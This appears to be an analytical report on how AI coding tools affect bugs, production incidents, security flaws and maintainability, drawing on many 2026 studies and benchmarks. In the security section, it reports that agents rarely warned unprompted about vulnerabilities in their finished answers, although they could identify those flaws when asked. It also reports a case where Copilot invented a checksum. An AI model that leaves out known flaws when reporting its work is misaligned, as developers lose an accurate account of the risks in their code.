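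Timing can also lower the ratio, because the published definition doesn't limit the fixes to those made after a project adopted an agent. Suppose people make 200 commits before adoption, and then people and an agent make 100 each. A fifth of all human commits fix bugs, and after adoption half of those fixes follow an agent's commit. The agent made 25% of all commits but precedes only 10 of the 60 human fixes, or 17%, so the ratio is 0.67 even though the agent's commits and people's commits are equally good.

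Khosravani and Mockus checked their method against ordinary line-level SZZ on 357 pairs of a human fix and a file. The two methods agreed in 99% of cases on whether AI or a person had made the earlier change. But line-level SZZ attributed the earlier change to AI in only 1.1% of cases, so labelling every earlier change as human would have matched it about as often. The data also lack 15% to 46% of the more recent commits, so the previous commit on record is often not the real one. Khosravani and Mockus call these ratios the weakest of their evidence on quality.

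A better benchmark would be how often AI commits precede human commits that don't fix bugs. If that rate were also about a third of AI's overall share, the result for Claude Code would only show that people and agents tend to work on different files.

### Bug-inducing commits in agents' pull requests

In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development*, Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026) more directly compared 2,275 merged pull requests from agents with the same number from people, using popular Python repositories from the AIDev dataset. They searched commit messages for words such as "bug", "crash" and "fix", and traced the fixes with a standard implementation of SZZ. They also divided each repository's period of agent use into four equal parts.

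In every quarter, agents' pull requests contained a bug-inducing commit less often than people's did. The difference was statistically significant only in the fourth quarter (*p* = 0.021), and Mazloomzadeh and colleagues class that effect as negligible. That result is weak because they ran four such tests, and a common correction for multiple testing would require a *p*-value below 0.0125.

The share of agents' pull requests that introduced bugs also fell between the second and third quarters. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues suggest that reviewers had learned to work with agents or that the models had improved. A simpler explanation is that developers had less time to find bugs in the later pull requests before data collection ended on 20 November 2025. Comparing agents with people in the same quarter largely avoids this problem.

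The study covers only merged work, and reviewers had rejected more of the agents' pull requests. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues estimated the chance of merging at 43% for Devin and 84% for Claude Code, with the other agents in between, while developers merged about 85% of human pull requests. Their result therefore shows that agents' code did not introduce noticeably more bugs than human code once it had passed review. Xia and Miller studied different projects with a different method and found that bug fixes later modified a larger share of agents' lines than of human lines, which suggests the opposite. SZZ is wrong often enough that agents' merged code could have somewhat more or somewhat fewer bugs than people's.

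### The kinds of mistakes developers attribute to AI

*AI-Generated Code Issues* (Tufano, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) lists 87 types of problem with AI-generated code, which a count of bugs wouldn't show. The researchers used three sources. They searched commit messages from January 2022 to October 2025 for phrases such as "fixed bug introduced by Copilot". Of the 914 matches, only 230 were usable. Another 485 were false matches, for example because AI had found the bug instead of causing it, and the rest were duplicates or no longer accessible. The researchers also read 299 shared conversations in which ChatGPT appeared to apologise for a mistake, and interviewed 20 people who use AI coding tools.

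Code that did the wrong thing made up 38.8% of the problems. About a quarter were errors that typically stop code from building or running, such as calls to functions that don't exist, and 11.8% involved code that was hard to read or maintain. In one commit, Copilot correctly updated the version number of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, but invented the checksum that the script used to verify the download, so the script would have rejected the correct file.

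The three sources reveal different mistakes. Tufano and colleagues found 54 cases of a fundamentally wrong approach in the conversations but only 7 in the commits, probably because developers rarely commit code that obviously does the wrong thing. Studies of repositories therefore miss many of AI's worst mistakes and the time developers spend catching them. Of the 20 people interviewed, 16 had at some point given up on an AI solution because they couldn't make it work.

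SZZ is bad at tracing some of the mistakes that reached the repositories. In 13 cases the committed code didn't handle an unusual input, and in 12 it had too few error checks. Developers often fix such problems by adding a check, which may leave SZZ with no deleted line to trace. If AI-written code has more of these bugs than human code, SZZ will underestimate AI's share of bugs. Tufano and colleagues had no human comparison group, so they couldn't test whether AI-written code has more of them. Eight of their interviewees thought that many AI faults resemble human ones.

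The broad categories are more reliable than the 87 types. When two researchers independently labelled the same commit, before discussing their disagreements, they chose the same broad category in 65% of cases but shared a specific label in only 44%. Of the 186 problems for which Tufano and colleagues identified a clear cause, 70 came from the developer's prompt rather than the model, usually because the prompt left out a requirement.

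### Survey evidence on failures in production

DORA, a research programme at Google, surveys software professionals every year about how quickly their teams release changes and how often those releases fail. In its 2024 survey, a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with 1.5% lower throughput and 7.2% lower stability. In 2025, greater use of AI was associated with higher throughput but still with lower stability. Nathen Harvey of DORA told TechTarget that this was no surprise, because teams under pressure to move faster tend to improve speed before stability.

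DORA's interpretation, quoted by the analyst firm RedMonk (2025), is that if two people have the same traits, environment and processes, the one who uses more AI will report less stable releases, but also higher personal effectiveness and better organisational performance. The survey compares people's own reports at one time, so it can't establish that AI caused the instability. DORA attributes the instability to teams producing more changes than their testing and feedback systems can handle (Google Cloud, 2025). Google sells AI coding tools, so it has little commercial reason to exaggerate this problem.

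DORA's 2026 evidence is thinner. In May, it published a report on the financial return from AI, according to DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026). *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (2026), a blog post about the same report, says that in DORA's model the share of changes that cause a failure rises from 5% to 6% after adoption. The post also mentions a 242% rise in incidents per pull request and a rise of nearly 60% in monthly incidents. Those two figures probably come from the company Faros AI, whose results they closely match, so they aren't independent confirmation.

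### Faros AI's incident figures

Faros AI's *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026) uses records from teams' work software instead of surveys, covering 22,000 developers in more than 4,000 teams over about two years. Faros compared each team's two quarters of lowest AI use to its two quarters of highest use. The company sells a platform for measuring engineering teams, so it benefits if managers believe that AI is causing problems they can't see.

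| Measure | Change from lowest to highest AI use |
|---|---|
| Incidents per pull request | +242.7% |
| Incidents per month | +57.9% |
| Bugs per developer | +54% |
| Bugs per pull request | +28.7% |
| Pull requests merged per developer | +16.2% |
| Average size of a pull request | +51.3% |
| Pull requests merged without review | +31.3% |

The headline figure, that incidents per pull request more than tripled, doesn't fit with the others. If monthly incidents rose by 57.9%, incidents per pull request could rise by 242.7% only if the number of pull requests fell by 54%. Yet each developer merged 16.2% more of them. Perhaps a few teams that started with almost no incidents had very large percentage increases, which would raise the average. Faros also had different data for different measures and required data from only six companies for each.

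Dividing the rise in monthly incidents by the rise in pull requests gives a more plausible increase of about 36% per pull request, if the number of developers stayed the same, which is close to the 28.7% rise in bugs per pull request. But the average pull request also grew by 51.3%, so incidents per changed line would have fallen by about 10% and bugs by about 15%. These calculations are rough because they combine averages from different teams, but larger pull requests could account for all of the increases per pull request. Faros acknowledges that it has not yet adjusted for size.

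The study also had no comparison group. AI use grew over the two years, so the quarters with the most AI use were mostly the later ones, and anything else that changed over that time would affect the results. Agents opened fewer than 1% of the pull requests, so the data mainly describe developers who use AI tools, including agents they direct.

Faros and DORA disagree about whether good engineering practices help. DORA found that AI amplifies a team's existing strengths and weaknesses, while Faros reports the same deterioration in teams with strong practices as in others. Faros argues that developers who feel productive may not notice problems that appear later. This is a reasonable criticism of surveys, but Faros's own figures are too inconsistent to settle the question.

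More recent data suggest some improvement. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026) covers 22 million automated build and test runs from August 2026, five months after Faros completed its analysis. The share of successful runs on main branches had recovered from a five-year low, and developers were fixing broken main branches faster. Confident Commit is a newsletter from CircleCI, which sells the service that runs these checks. The checks mostly catch problems before they affect users, so production failures may not have fallen as much as build and test failures.

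Neither DORA nor Faros traced individual failures to the changes that caused them. To show that AI-written code caused a particular outage, the affected company would have to identify the faulty change, know who or what wrote it, and publish both facts.

### Why failures can rise while the failure rate stays flat

Even if AI-written changes are no more likely to fail than human ones, a team that makes more changes will have more failures:

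failures per month = changes per month × share of changes that fail.

Suppose the invoice company releases 200 changes a month and 2% of them cause a failure, for a total of four failures. With coding agents, it releases 450 changes a month at the same failure rate and has nine failures. If each failure takes a developer two days to repair, the repair work grows from 8 days a month to 18, nearly all of one person's time. To stay at four failures, the company would have to reduce the failure rate to 0.9%.

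Spotify's monthly merged changes more than doubled with AI, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026), and the company responded by reviewing its testing, monitoring and ability to undo faulty releases. If a company doubled its changes and its failure rate rose from 5% to 6%, as in DORA's model, it would have 2.4 times as many failures. Most of the increase would come from the larger number of changes.

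Failures may also become harder to diagnose. The invoice company used to release about 19 changes every two working days and now releases about 43, assuming 21 working days in a month. If a failure appears two working days after the release that caused it, a developer now has more than twice as many recent changes to check.

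## Security flaws that enter and spread through a codebase

Users eventually run into most bugs and report them. A security flaw may cause no trouble for years, until an attacker finds it, so user complaints and ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal it. Researchers instead count insecure AI-written code in three ways, which are easy to confuse.

| Count | When a flaw enters the count | Main blind spot |
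|---|---|---|
| Failed security tests | A model writes it while solving a test task | How often real work resembles the test |
| Flaws added to repositories | A scanner flags it in a real change | Flaws the scanner has no rule for |
| Published vulnerabilities traced to AI | Someone finds, fixes and publishes it, and the AI tool left a signature | Flaws that are still undiscovered, and AI code without a signature |

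### Failed tests and flaws in real projects

The *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) from Veracode, which sells security tools, tested 11 models on 80 programming tasks that called for secure code, without mentioning security in the prompts. The average pass rate was 56%, and the best model reached 68%. In October, Veracode (2026) reported an average of 62%, with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol tied for first at 73%.

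Veracode's October test covered 18 models and four kinds of flaw, according to *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy* (Vonk, 2026). Models passed about 87% of the tasks on cryptography and 84% of those on SQL injection, where an attacker's input runs as a database command. Both figures had barely changed since July. Models passed only 18% of the tasks on cross-site scripting, where an attacker's code runs in another visitor's browser, up from 15%. The fourth kind, log injection, lets an attacker forge entries in a program's records. Because the other three pass rates changed so little, the rise in the average must come mostly from log injection or from changes in which models and tasks Veracode used.

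Veracode chose tasks that give the model a chance to make one of these mistakes, so the 38% failure rate is not the share of all AI-written code that is insecure. Most changes to real software offer no such chance. *The Quiet Contributions* (Hasan, Rabbi and Zibran, 2026) scanned popular Python repositories before and after 4,762 agent pull requests that nobody had commented on. The number of security warnings stayed the same in 98.5% of cases.

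That result is reassuring about routine changes, but it is narrow. Codex opened 4,557 of the pull requests, and all the warnings came from one scanner. The figure also measures only the net change, so a pull request that fixes one flaw and adds another counts as harmless. For most agents, the share of pull requests that introduced the most common flaw equaled the share that fixed it. Hasan and colleagues attribute this to coincidence, but the same pattern would appear if their method counted a warning on moved code as both a fix and a new flaw.

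Fewer than a tenth of the AI commits that Liu and colleagues studied introduced any warnings, but those commits still added about 22,700 security warnings. Even changes meant to improve security can add flaws. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) examined 675 such pull requests from agents. Among those still awaiting a decision, it reports new weaknesses in 15 of Copilot's 69 and 5 of Cursor's 12. These groups are small, and reviewers could still have caught the problems before merging.

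### Tracing published vulnerabilities to AI tools

A CVE is an entry in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* looks for CVEs and similar public notices, called advisories, that describe flaws in AI-written code. Vibe Security Radar works in five main steps:

1. Collect advisories from public databases.
2. Find the commit that fixed each vulnerability, using links in the advisory or a search of commit messages.
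3. Use `git blame` to find the commits that introduced the faulty lines, looking only at files relevant to the flaw.
4. Check those commits for the signatures of about 40 AI tools, such as co-author lines and bot addresses.
5. Have a language model study the fix and judge whether the signed commit really introduced the flaw.

The last step matters because an AI commit may have edited the same file without causing the problem. The third step, like SZZ, works poorly on fixes that only add code, such as adding a missing login check. The project may therefore miss some of the mistakes that most worry its founder, Hanqing Zhao. Zhao told Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes* that an agent that builds something without authentication has made a design flaw, not a typo.

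The lab found about 18 cases in seven months of 2025. It then found 6 in January 2026, 15 in February and 35 in March, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*. The latest available total is 78 cases from 1 May 2025 to 24 March 2026, 43 of them of high or critical severity.

The project's documentation describes its numbers as "a strict lower bound". Of the 46,831 advisories it had scanned, only 24% came with a fix, and the Radar can't trace the rest. It also misses AI code without a signature and flaws that never receive a public identifier. Zhao estimates that the true number is 5 to 10 times higher, or roughly 400 to 700 cases in open-source software. This estimate is an informed guess based partly on projects such as the AI assistant OpenClaw, which had more than 300 advisories and relied heavily on AI-written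 code. Its developers had removed most of the AI signatures, and the Radar could confirm only about 20 cases.

The count also doesn't show what share of vulnerabilities AI caused. Dividing 78 by 46,831 gives 0.17%, but Zhao told The Register for *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure* that the remaining cases are ones where the lab couldn't detect AI involvement, not necessarily ones where people wrote the code. The count is even less useful for estimating how often AI code is vulnerable, which would require knowing how much code AI wrote. The rise from 6 to 35 could reflect more AI-written code, more people looking for flaws, more signatures, or worse code.

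Tools that sign their commits look less secure in the Radar's count. Suppose two tools each introduce 100 vulnerabilities that later become public. If one signs 90% of its commits and the other 10%, the Radar could find 90 cases for the first and only 10 for the second. Claude Code appeared most often among the first 74 cases, but Zhao attributes this mostly to the fact that it always leaves a signature. Copilot's inline suggestions leave none. A vendor could therefore lower its count by removing the signature.

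The total number of CVEs is a poor substitute. Empirical Security's *Looking for the AI vulnerability flood* shows that monthly publications have risen since 2017, and faster since October 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared. Some CVEs are also fake. *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security company JFrog found that AI had invented 54 of 55 vulnerabilities published from one GitHub repository. The fakes still reached the US government's database. The Radar should be less exposed to them because it relies on tracing a real fix.

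### Whether agents copy insecure code

All these counts treat each flaw as a separate event, but one flaw can lead to others if agents use insecure code as a model for new code. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving agents identical tasks and changing only the security of the surrounding code.

In the first experiment, agents built 96 small web applications in a project that already contained up to five others. The new application didn't depend on the existing ones, so the agents had no need to read them. The researchers prepared a secure and an insecure version of each existing application, and also ran the tasks without any existing applications. A new application passed if it worked correctly and withstood a set of attacks.

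The second experiment used 20 tasks from five real projects written in C and C++, where memory-handling mistakes often cause security flaws. The researchers removed the part of a function where developers had once made such a mistake and asked the agent to write it again. Similar code elsewhere in the project was secure in one version of the task and insecure in the other. An answer passed if the project built and an input known to trigger the old flaw no longer did so.

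| | Web applications | C and C++ projects |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | GLM 5.3, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol | The same three, plus Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra |
| Effect of insecure code, compared with none | −3.4 points | Not tested |
| Effect of secure code, compared with none | +4.4 points | Not tested |
| Gap between secure and insecure surroundings | 7.8 points | 35.4 points |

The figures are average changes in the pass rate, in percentage points. Every agent did worse when the surrounding code was insecure. In the C and C++ projects, the gap ranged from 25 to 49 points. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest gap, passing 91% of the time with secure surrounding code and 42% with insecure code. Agents copied good patterns too, so cleaning up old code should make new code safer.

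The agents' results barely changed when the neighbouring applications had kinds of flaw that couldn't occur in the new one. Agents seem to imitate the insecure code they see without becoming careless in general.

The 35-point gap probably overstates the effect on everyday work. Sun and colleagues chose tasks with similar code elsewhere in the project, and their automatic search found such code for only 253 of 804 candidates. The C and C++ tests also checked only whether the project built, not whether the new code did its job, so some of the "secure" answers may not have worked. The comparison between the two versions is still fair because everything else stayed the same.

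Instructions changed how much the agents copied. When the prompt told them to follow the project's existing style, which is common advice, the gaps in the C and C++ projects widened to between 39 and 55 points. Warning them not to copy bugs, or reminding them to write secure code, narrowed the gaps to between 11 and 32 points. In the web applications, secure neighbours also helped less with the warning than with the style instruction, which suggests that the agents relied less on all existing code, not just the bad parts.

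When Sun and colleagues asked three agents to review their own vulnerable answers, the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases on average. When asked to explain their choices, they reported following similarly vulnerable code in 76.5% of cases. But agents rarely warned about the flaw unprompted when they finished the task. Claude Opus 5.5 did so most often, in 11.8% of its vulnerable answers, and three of the five agents never did. A separate review step might therefore catch many of these flaws, but the researchers didn't ask for reviews of secure answers, so they don't know how many false alarms it would raise.

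This is the best evidence that security problems can compound, but the experiments cover a single step. Sun and colleagues warn that copied flaws could become examples for later work and steadily degrade a codebase. A rough calculation shows how far that might go. Suppose GPT-5.6 Sol writes all new code of this kind, nobody repairs anything, and the risk rises in proportion to *u*, the share of similar existing code that is insecure. Its results imply that

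chance that new code is insecure = 9% + 49% × *u*.

In a project that starts out fully secure, 9% of the first additions are insecure. Later additions are slightly worse because the agent now has some insecure code to copy. The decline stops when new code is as insecure as the existing code, which happens when the insecure share, *u*, reaches 0.09 / 0.51, or about 18%. Copying would roughly double the long-run share of insecure code, but wouldn't make the whole codebase insecure. A project that started above 18% would improve.

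With the security reminder, the same agent passed every attempt when the surrounding code was secure and 68% when it was insecure. In this model, the insecure share would shrink towards zero as the project grew. Twenty selected tasks are too few to make that prediction reliable, but it shows that a small improvement in each change can have a larger effect over many changes.

Each imitation also needs its own repair, as the copy of `parse_date` did.

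### Agents in security fixes

Agents also help remove vulnerabilities. *Agents on the Patch Path* (Segal, Segal et al., 2026) searched the commits cited in advisories that GitHub had reviewed by 23 September 2026. It found 448 advisories with a cited commit that credited an AI tool, and another 21 where the commit only added an agent's instructions or settings. Together these made up 1.0% of reviewed advisories in 2025 and 4.1% in 2026, ranging from 6.4% to 9.9% per month from July to September. About half concerned flaws of high or critical severity, a share similar to that of other advisories from the same months.

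The growth outpaced a large rise in advisories overall, from fewer than 3,700 a year in 2023–2025 to 10,492 in the first nine months of 2026. But part of it could come from more consistent signing. Segal and colleagues also didn't check what each cited commit did. Most advisories cite the fix itself, but some cite a test or a release, and a credited agent may have done only part of the work. They didn't assess whether the fixes were good. They also discarded 29 advisories because the search had counted two human contributors called Devin as the agent of that name.

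The ratio of these 469 advisories to the Radar's 78, about six to one, is not a reliable measure of how many vulnerabilities agents fix for each one they create. The Radar's data end six months earlier, and the two projects scan different sets of advisories. Even if the periods matched, the comparison would favour agents, because a fix enters the record when someone publishes the advisory, while a flaw an agent wrote the same day may stay hidden for years.

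### The delay before a flaw becomes public

A flaw can be counted only after a developer merges the code, someone discovers the problem, and the maintainers confirm it, fix it and publish an advisory. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) measures part of this delay as the time between a vendor reserving a CVE number and publishing the entry. The vendor already knows about the flaw when it reserves the number, so this is a minimum for the time from discovery to disclosure. It doesn't include the time the flaw was in the code before anyone noticed it.

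GitHub's review adds a further wait. Segal and colleagues found that the median wait was 0.4 days between July 2022 and August 2025 for advisories that began in a project's own repository. For more recent advisories outside their agent group, the median was 6.0 days, and a backlog grew from May 2026.

The wait for discovery is probably the longest and can make any recent model look safe. Suppose two models each introduce 100 flaws, and every month people find and publish 5% of those still hidden. 60 of the older model's flaws are public after 18 months, but only 14 of the newer model's are public after three. The older model appears about four times as dangerous, although the two are equally safe. The Radar's 78 cases provide no evidence about models released after March 2026, and very little about those released shortly before.

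A fairer comparison would count the flaws made public within a set period after merging, such as six months, in the same amount of code from each model. But the results would take six months, and developers may have switched to another model by then. Tests like Veracode's produce results immediately, but their tasks may not resemble a team's own work.

Even equal waiting periods don't guarantee a fair comparison between models, because the search for flaws may intensify over time. AI systems now look for vulnerabilities, and *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* cites memory flaws that Google's Big Sleep agent found in the database engine SQLite. If people and agents search harder in 2027 than they did in 2025, they will find more flaws in six-month-old code, and the newer model will look worse than it is. Researchers could partly correct for this by tracking human-written code merged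 in the same months, if they can still find enough of it.

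## Whether AI-written code makes the next change harder

Warnings, bugs and security flaws are indirect signs of how hard code will be to change. Researchers can measure that difficulty more directly by giving a person or a coding agent another task on the code and recording whether they succeed and how much effort it takes. Several teams did this with coding agents in 2026, and an earlier experiment did it with people.

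### Agents that extend their own programs

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) contains 36 programming problems that grow in stages called checkpoints, 196 in total. An agent writes a program for the first checkpoint, then has to extend its own code to meet new requirements at each later one. It starts each checkpoint with no record of earlier conversations. The requirements describe only what a user of the program would see, so the agent decides how to structure the code. Hidden tests check the result. In one problem, the agent builds a search tool for Python code, adds JavaScript and C++ at the second checkpoint, and adds three more languages at the fifth. An agent that scattered Python-specific logic through its first version will have a lot to rewrite.

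Besides running the tests, the team scored the code at every checkpoint in two ways. Erosion measures how much of a program's complexity is concentrated in functions that are already complex:

mass of a function = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

erosion = mass of functions with complexity above 10 ÷ mass of all functions.

Verbosity measures wasted lines:

verbosity = lines that match a wasteful pattern or repeat other code ÷ all lines.

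Suppose the invoice software has one large function with 100 lines and a complexity of 20, and 25 small ones with 16 lines and a complexity of 2 each. The large function has a mass of 20 × 10 = 200, and the small ones have a combined mass of 25 × 2 × 4 = 200, so erosion is 0.5. An agent needs to add 44 lines with five decision points. If it adds them to the large function, that function's mass rises to 25 × 12 = 300 and erosion rises to 0.6. If it puts them in a separate function, erosion falls to 0.45.

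As agents using 15 different models worked through a problem, erosion rose in 77% of cases and verbosity in 75.5%. In one problem with eight checkpoints, Claude Opus 4.7's main function grew from 38 lines to 240, and its complexity rose from 13 to 92. The function handled seven command options with seven nearly identical pairs of branches, which a short shared function could have replaced.

The agents also succeeded less often as the programs grew. They passed the core tests, which cover behaviour that the requirements state explicitly, at 64.6% of checkpoints at the start and 35.5% at the end, while the average cost per checkpoint more than doubled. No agent passed every test for any problem. The decline can't be attributed to the agents' earlier code, because the later requirements may have been harder and there were no human-written versions of the programs for comparison.

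### Agents' programs and human repositories

For a human baseline, Orlanski and colleagues scored 473 open-source Python repositories. The human code averaged 0.34 for erosion and 0.19 for verbosity, while the agents' code averaged 0.68 and 0.44. The human projects ranged from hobby code to major frameworks, and erosion was about the same at every level of popularity. The agents' higher scores are therefore unlikely to be due only to a comparison with famous, well-kept projects. However, the agents were writing new command-line tools and web services, while many of the human projects were mature libraries.

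The comparison of growth rates is weaker. Erosion in the agents' code rose by 0.026 per checkpoint, about five times the median rise of 0.005 between sampled commits in the human projects. But each checkpoint adds a whole feature. Even late in a problem, agents changed lines equal to about 30% of the program at each checkpoint, while an ordinary commit to a large framework changes a tiny fraction of the code and can hardly affect its average. A fairer comparison would measure the change in erosion per line added.

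The team also tested whether better instructions would help. One prompt listed wasteful patterns to avoid, and another told the agent to write a plan before coding. With the list of patterns, GPT 5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21 and its verbosity from 0.32 to 0.21. Two other OpenAI models also improved substantially, though less. The prompts mainly lowered the starting level, and the code then usually got worse at about the same rate as without them. The list of patterns is still useful, because it lowered average erosion by 0.22 to 0.28, about as much as an average agent adds in eight to eleven checkpoints, and no problem in the benchmark has more than eight.

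Cleaner code did not make the agents more successful. With the list of patterns, the share of checkpoints where they passed all tests fell by 2.4 percentage points on average. Erosion at one checkpoint also had almost no correlation with the pass rate at the next (−0.02) and only a weak correlation with the cost of the next (0.17). The number of lines in the program correlated more strongly with both (−0.21 and 0.50), though programs are also longest at the late checkpoints, where the requirements may be hardest. Agents do erode code, but these results give little reason to think that erosion makes them fail at the next change.

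### Newer models on the same problems

Snorkel AI, which helps fund the benchmark, publishes a leaderboard called *SlopCode Bench*. By late November 2026 the leaderboard included several models newer than those in the paper, but not GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

| Model and effort setting | Passed all tests so far | Passed the new checkpoint's tests | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
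| GPT 5.5, high | 14.8% | 28.1% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| GPT 5.6 Sol, extra high | 14.3% | 32.1% | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| GPT 6 Astra, extra high | 16.3% | 31.6% | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| GPT 6 Astra, medium | 14.8% | 29.1% | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, extra high | 12.8% | 27.6% | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 14.3% | 29.6% | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, extra high | 13.3% | 27.6% | 0.47 | 0.24 |

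The best result for passing all tests, including those from earlier checkpoints, rose from 29 of the 196 checkpoints to 32. This is very little progress for models much more capable than GPT 5.5. One possible reason is that a single failed test fails a checkpoint, and agents have to guess how the program should handle some unusual inputs. Claude Opus 5.5 at its medium setting passed the core tests at about 74% of checkpoints, so most of its failures involved less explicit requirements or features it had broken earlier. Passing all tests may therefore measure attention to edge cases as much as good design.

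At the highest effort setting, GPT 6 Astra's code was less verbose than the average human repository, but its erosion was still well above the human average. No newer model on the board came close to 0.34. The effort setting mattered as much as the choice of model, since both GPT 6 Astra and Opus 5.5 produced code that was much more eroded at medium effort. A team that wants to know how its agent's code will age should measure that code at the effort setting the team uses.

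### Agents working through months of real history

*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses real projects instead of invented ones. Each of its 100 tasks starts from an old version of a Python repository, and the goal is to reach a newer version that is, on average, 233 days and 71 commits ahead. In each of up to 20 rounds, one agent reads the failing tests and writes requirements, and another changes the code to meet them.

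The score for each round, *a*, is the share of the gap in passing tests that the agents have closed, or a negative number if fewer tests pass than at the start. The overall score is a weighted average over the rounds:

EvoScore = Σ γ^*i* × *a*ᵢ ÷ Σ γ^*i*.

If γ is 1, every round counts equally. A larger γ gives more weight to later rounds, when the agents have to work with the results of their earlier decisions.

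Most of the 20 models broke at least one previously passing test in more than three quarters of the tasks, and only two models, both Claude Opus, did so in fewer than half. Those figures probably overstate the problem for everyday use, because Chen and colleagues forbade the agents to run tests, which a coding agent would normally do after each change. EvoScore also rises if a model is better at programming, whether or not its earlier code was easy to extend. To separate programming skill from how easy the code is to extend, researchers would need to have the same agent attempt the same task on code by different authors.

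### One task on two versions of the code

Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, made that comparison with a method called CodeThread. They started from existing benchmarks in which an agent resolves a real issue in an open-source project, and turned each issue into two tasks:

1. They emptied the functions that the issue concerns, leaving only their names and inputs, and had an agent write them again from a description.
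2. They kept the agent's version only if it passed all the tests that the original code had passed and did not already resolve the issue.
3. They had the agent resolve the issue twice, once starting from the original human code and once from the agent's version.

Because the issue, the agent and the tests are the same in both runs, a consistent difference must come from the earlier code. The table shows how much the share of resolved issues changed, in percentage points, when agents built on agent code instead of human code. It includes only the issues that all four models could attempt.

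| Benchmark | Issues | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | 99 | −5.1 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −6.1 |
| SWE-Bench Multilingual | 32 | −3.1 | +3.1 | −3.1 | −3.1 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 259 | −7.7 | +0.8 | −13.1 | −6.9 |
| FeatBench | 16 | +6.2 | −12.5 | −6.2 | 0.0 |

Agents did worse on agent-written code in 12 of the 16 comparisons. Some of the differences amount to only one or two issues. Each figure for SWE-Bench Multilingual is a net difference of one issue, and GPT-5's 12.5-point drop on FeatBench is a net difference of two. GLM 4.7's 13.1-point drop is better supported because it comes from 259 issues, but it is the largest of the 16 results and not typical.

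In about 2,500 comparisons across all the issues that each model attempted, the two versions led to different outcomes in 454 cases. The agent succeeded only on the human code in 292 of these (64.3%) and only on the agent code in the other 162. That net difference of 130 makes the success rate about 5 percentage points lower on the agent code.

### Differences that existing tests missed

Patel and colleagues looked for features of the code that predicted which version would succeed when the outcomes differed. Cyclomatic complexity, cognitive complexity and two measures of size, all calculated on the earlier code, had almost no predictive value, with estimated odds ratios between 0.92 and 1.03 (1 means no association). The increases in complexity that other researchers found after projects adopted AI tools are therefore weak evidence that agents will fail at later changes.

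Changes the agent made to how a function checks its inputs or handles errors were a better predictor. When the agent had made such changes, the odds that only the human version led to success were 1.83 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 2.92). A language model labeled which code had these changes, and a person who checked 50 of those labels agreed with 48.

In the invoice software, suppose the original `parse_date` raises an error when a date is blank, and an agent's rewritten version returns nothing. If no test covers blank dates, both versions pass. A later task is to show clients a list of spreadsheet rows with unreadable dates, and the obvious solution is to catch the error from `parse_date`. That works with the original, but with the agent's version, rows with blank dates never appear in the list.

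Such differences explain only part of the gap. Patel and colleagues examined 262 cases in which the agent succeeded when starting from the human code but failed when starting from earlier agent code that differed from it in more than style. The difference remained fully in place after the second task in 86% of cases, but a language model traced the failed test to it in only 21%. The cause of most of the other failures is unknown.

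The comparison may also be unfair to agents. The original code contains years of small decisions that nobody wrote down, and the hidden tests for the issue come from developers who worked with that code. A person who rewrote the same functions from a description would also have lost some of those decisions. Without human rewrites to compare against, CodeThread can't show how much of the 5-point loss comes from AI authorship and how much comes from rewriting working code.

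### Awkward code or broken tests

In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked agents to add to a project rather than rewrite parts of it. Their benchmark, SWE-Maintain, contains 100 sequences of three real changes from 50 Python repositories. An agent attempts the second and third changes twice, once on top of the developers' earlier changes and once on top of its own. Five coding systems, each with two models, produced 1,996 pairs of attempts.

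Agents completed the new task 5.6 percentage points less often when they built on their own work (95% interval 4.1 to 7.2). The loss grew from 4.0 points at the second change to 7.2 at the third. When success also required all tests from earlier changes to pass, the rate fell 14.0 points, from 33.6% to 19.6%.

Pan and colleagues then split the cases by whether the agent's own code passed the earlier tests before the agent began the new task. The differences below are in percentage points, and a negative number means the agent did worse on its own code.

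| State of the agent's own code at the start | Pairs | New task passes | New task and all earlier tests pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails some earlier tests | 1,349 | −7.6 | −21.9 |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | −1.4 | +2.3 |
| Passes all, and the new task isn't already done | 619 | −1.1 | +2.7 |

The cases that started with failing tests account for about 92% of the loss on new tasks. Part of the larger loss in the last column is automatic, because an agent can't meet that standard without repairing failures that nobody asked it to fix. But the failures also made the new task harder. In the python-unidiff project, an agent adding a function to read changes from text split the text into lines using a method that discarded the line endings. When it later had to accept text in another part of the program, it copied its own faulty method and failed again. Starting from the developers' code,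 the same agent copied their method and succeeded. Agents similarly imitated insecure code in the security experiments.

Pan and colleagues found no significant disadvantage once the inherited code passed all the earlier tests. They conclude that the debt agents leave is mainly broken behaviour rather than code that is harder to maintain. None of the six properties they examined in the agents' earlier changes, such as size and complexity, predicted when an agent would fail on its own code but succeed on the developers'. There were just 36 such failures, so the analysis could have found only strong associations.

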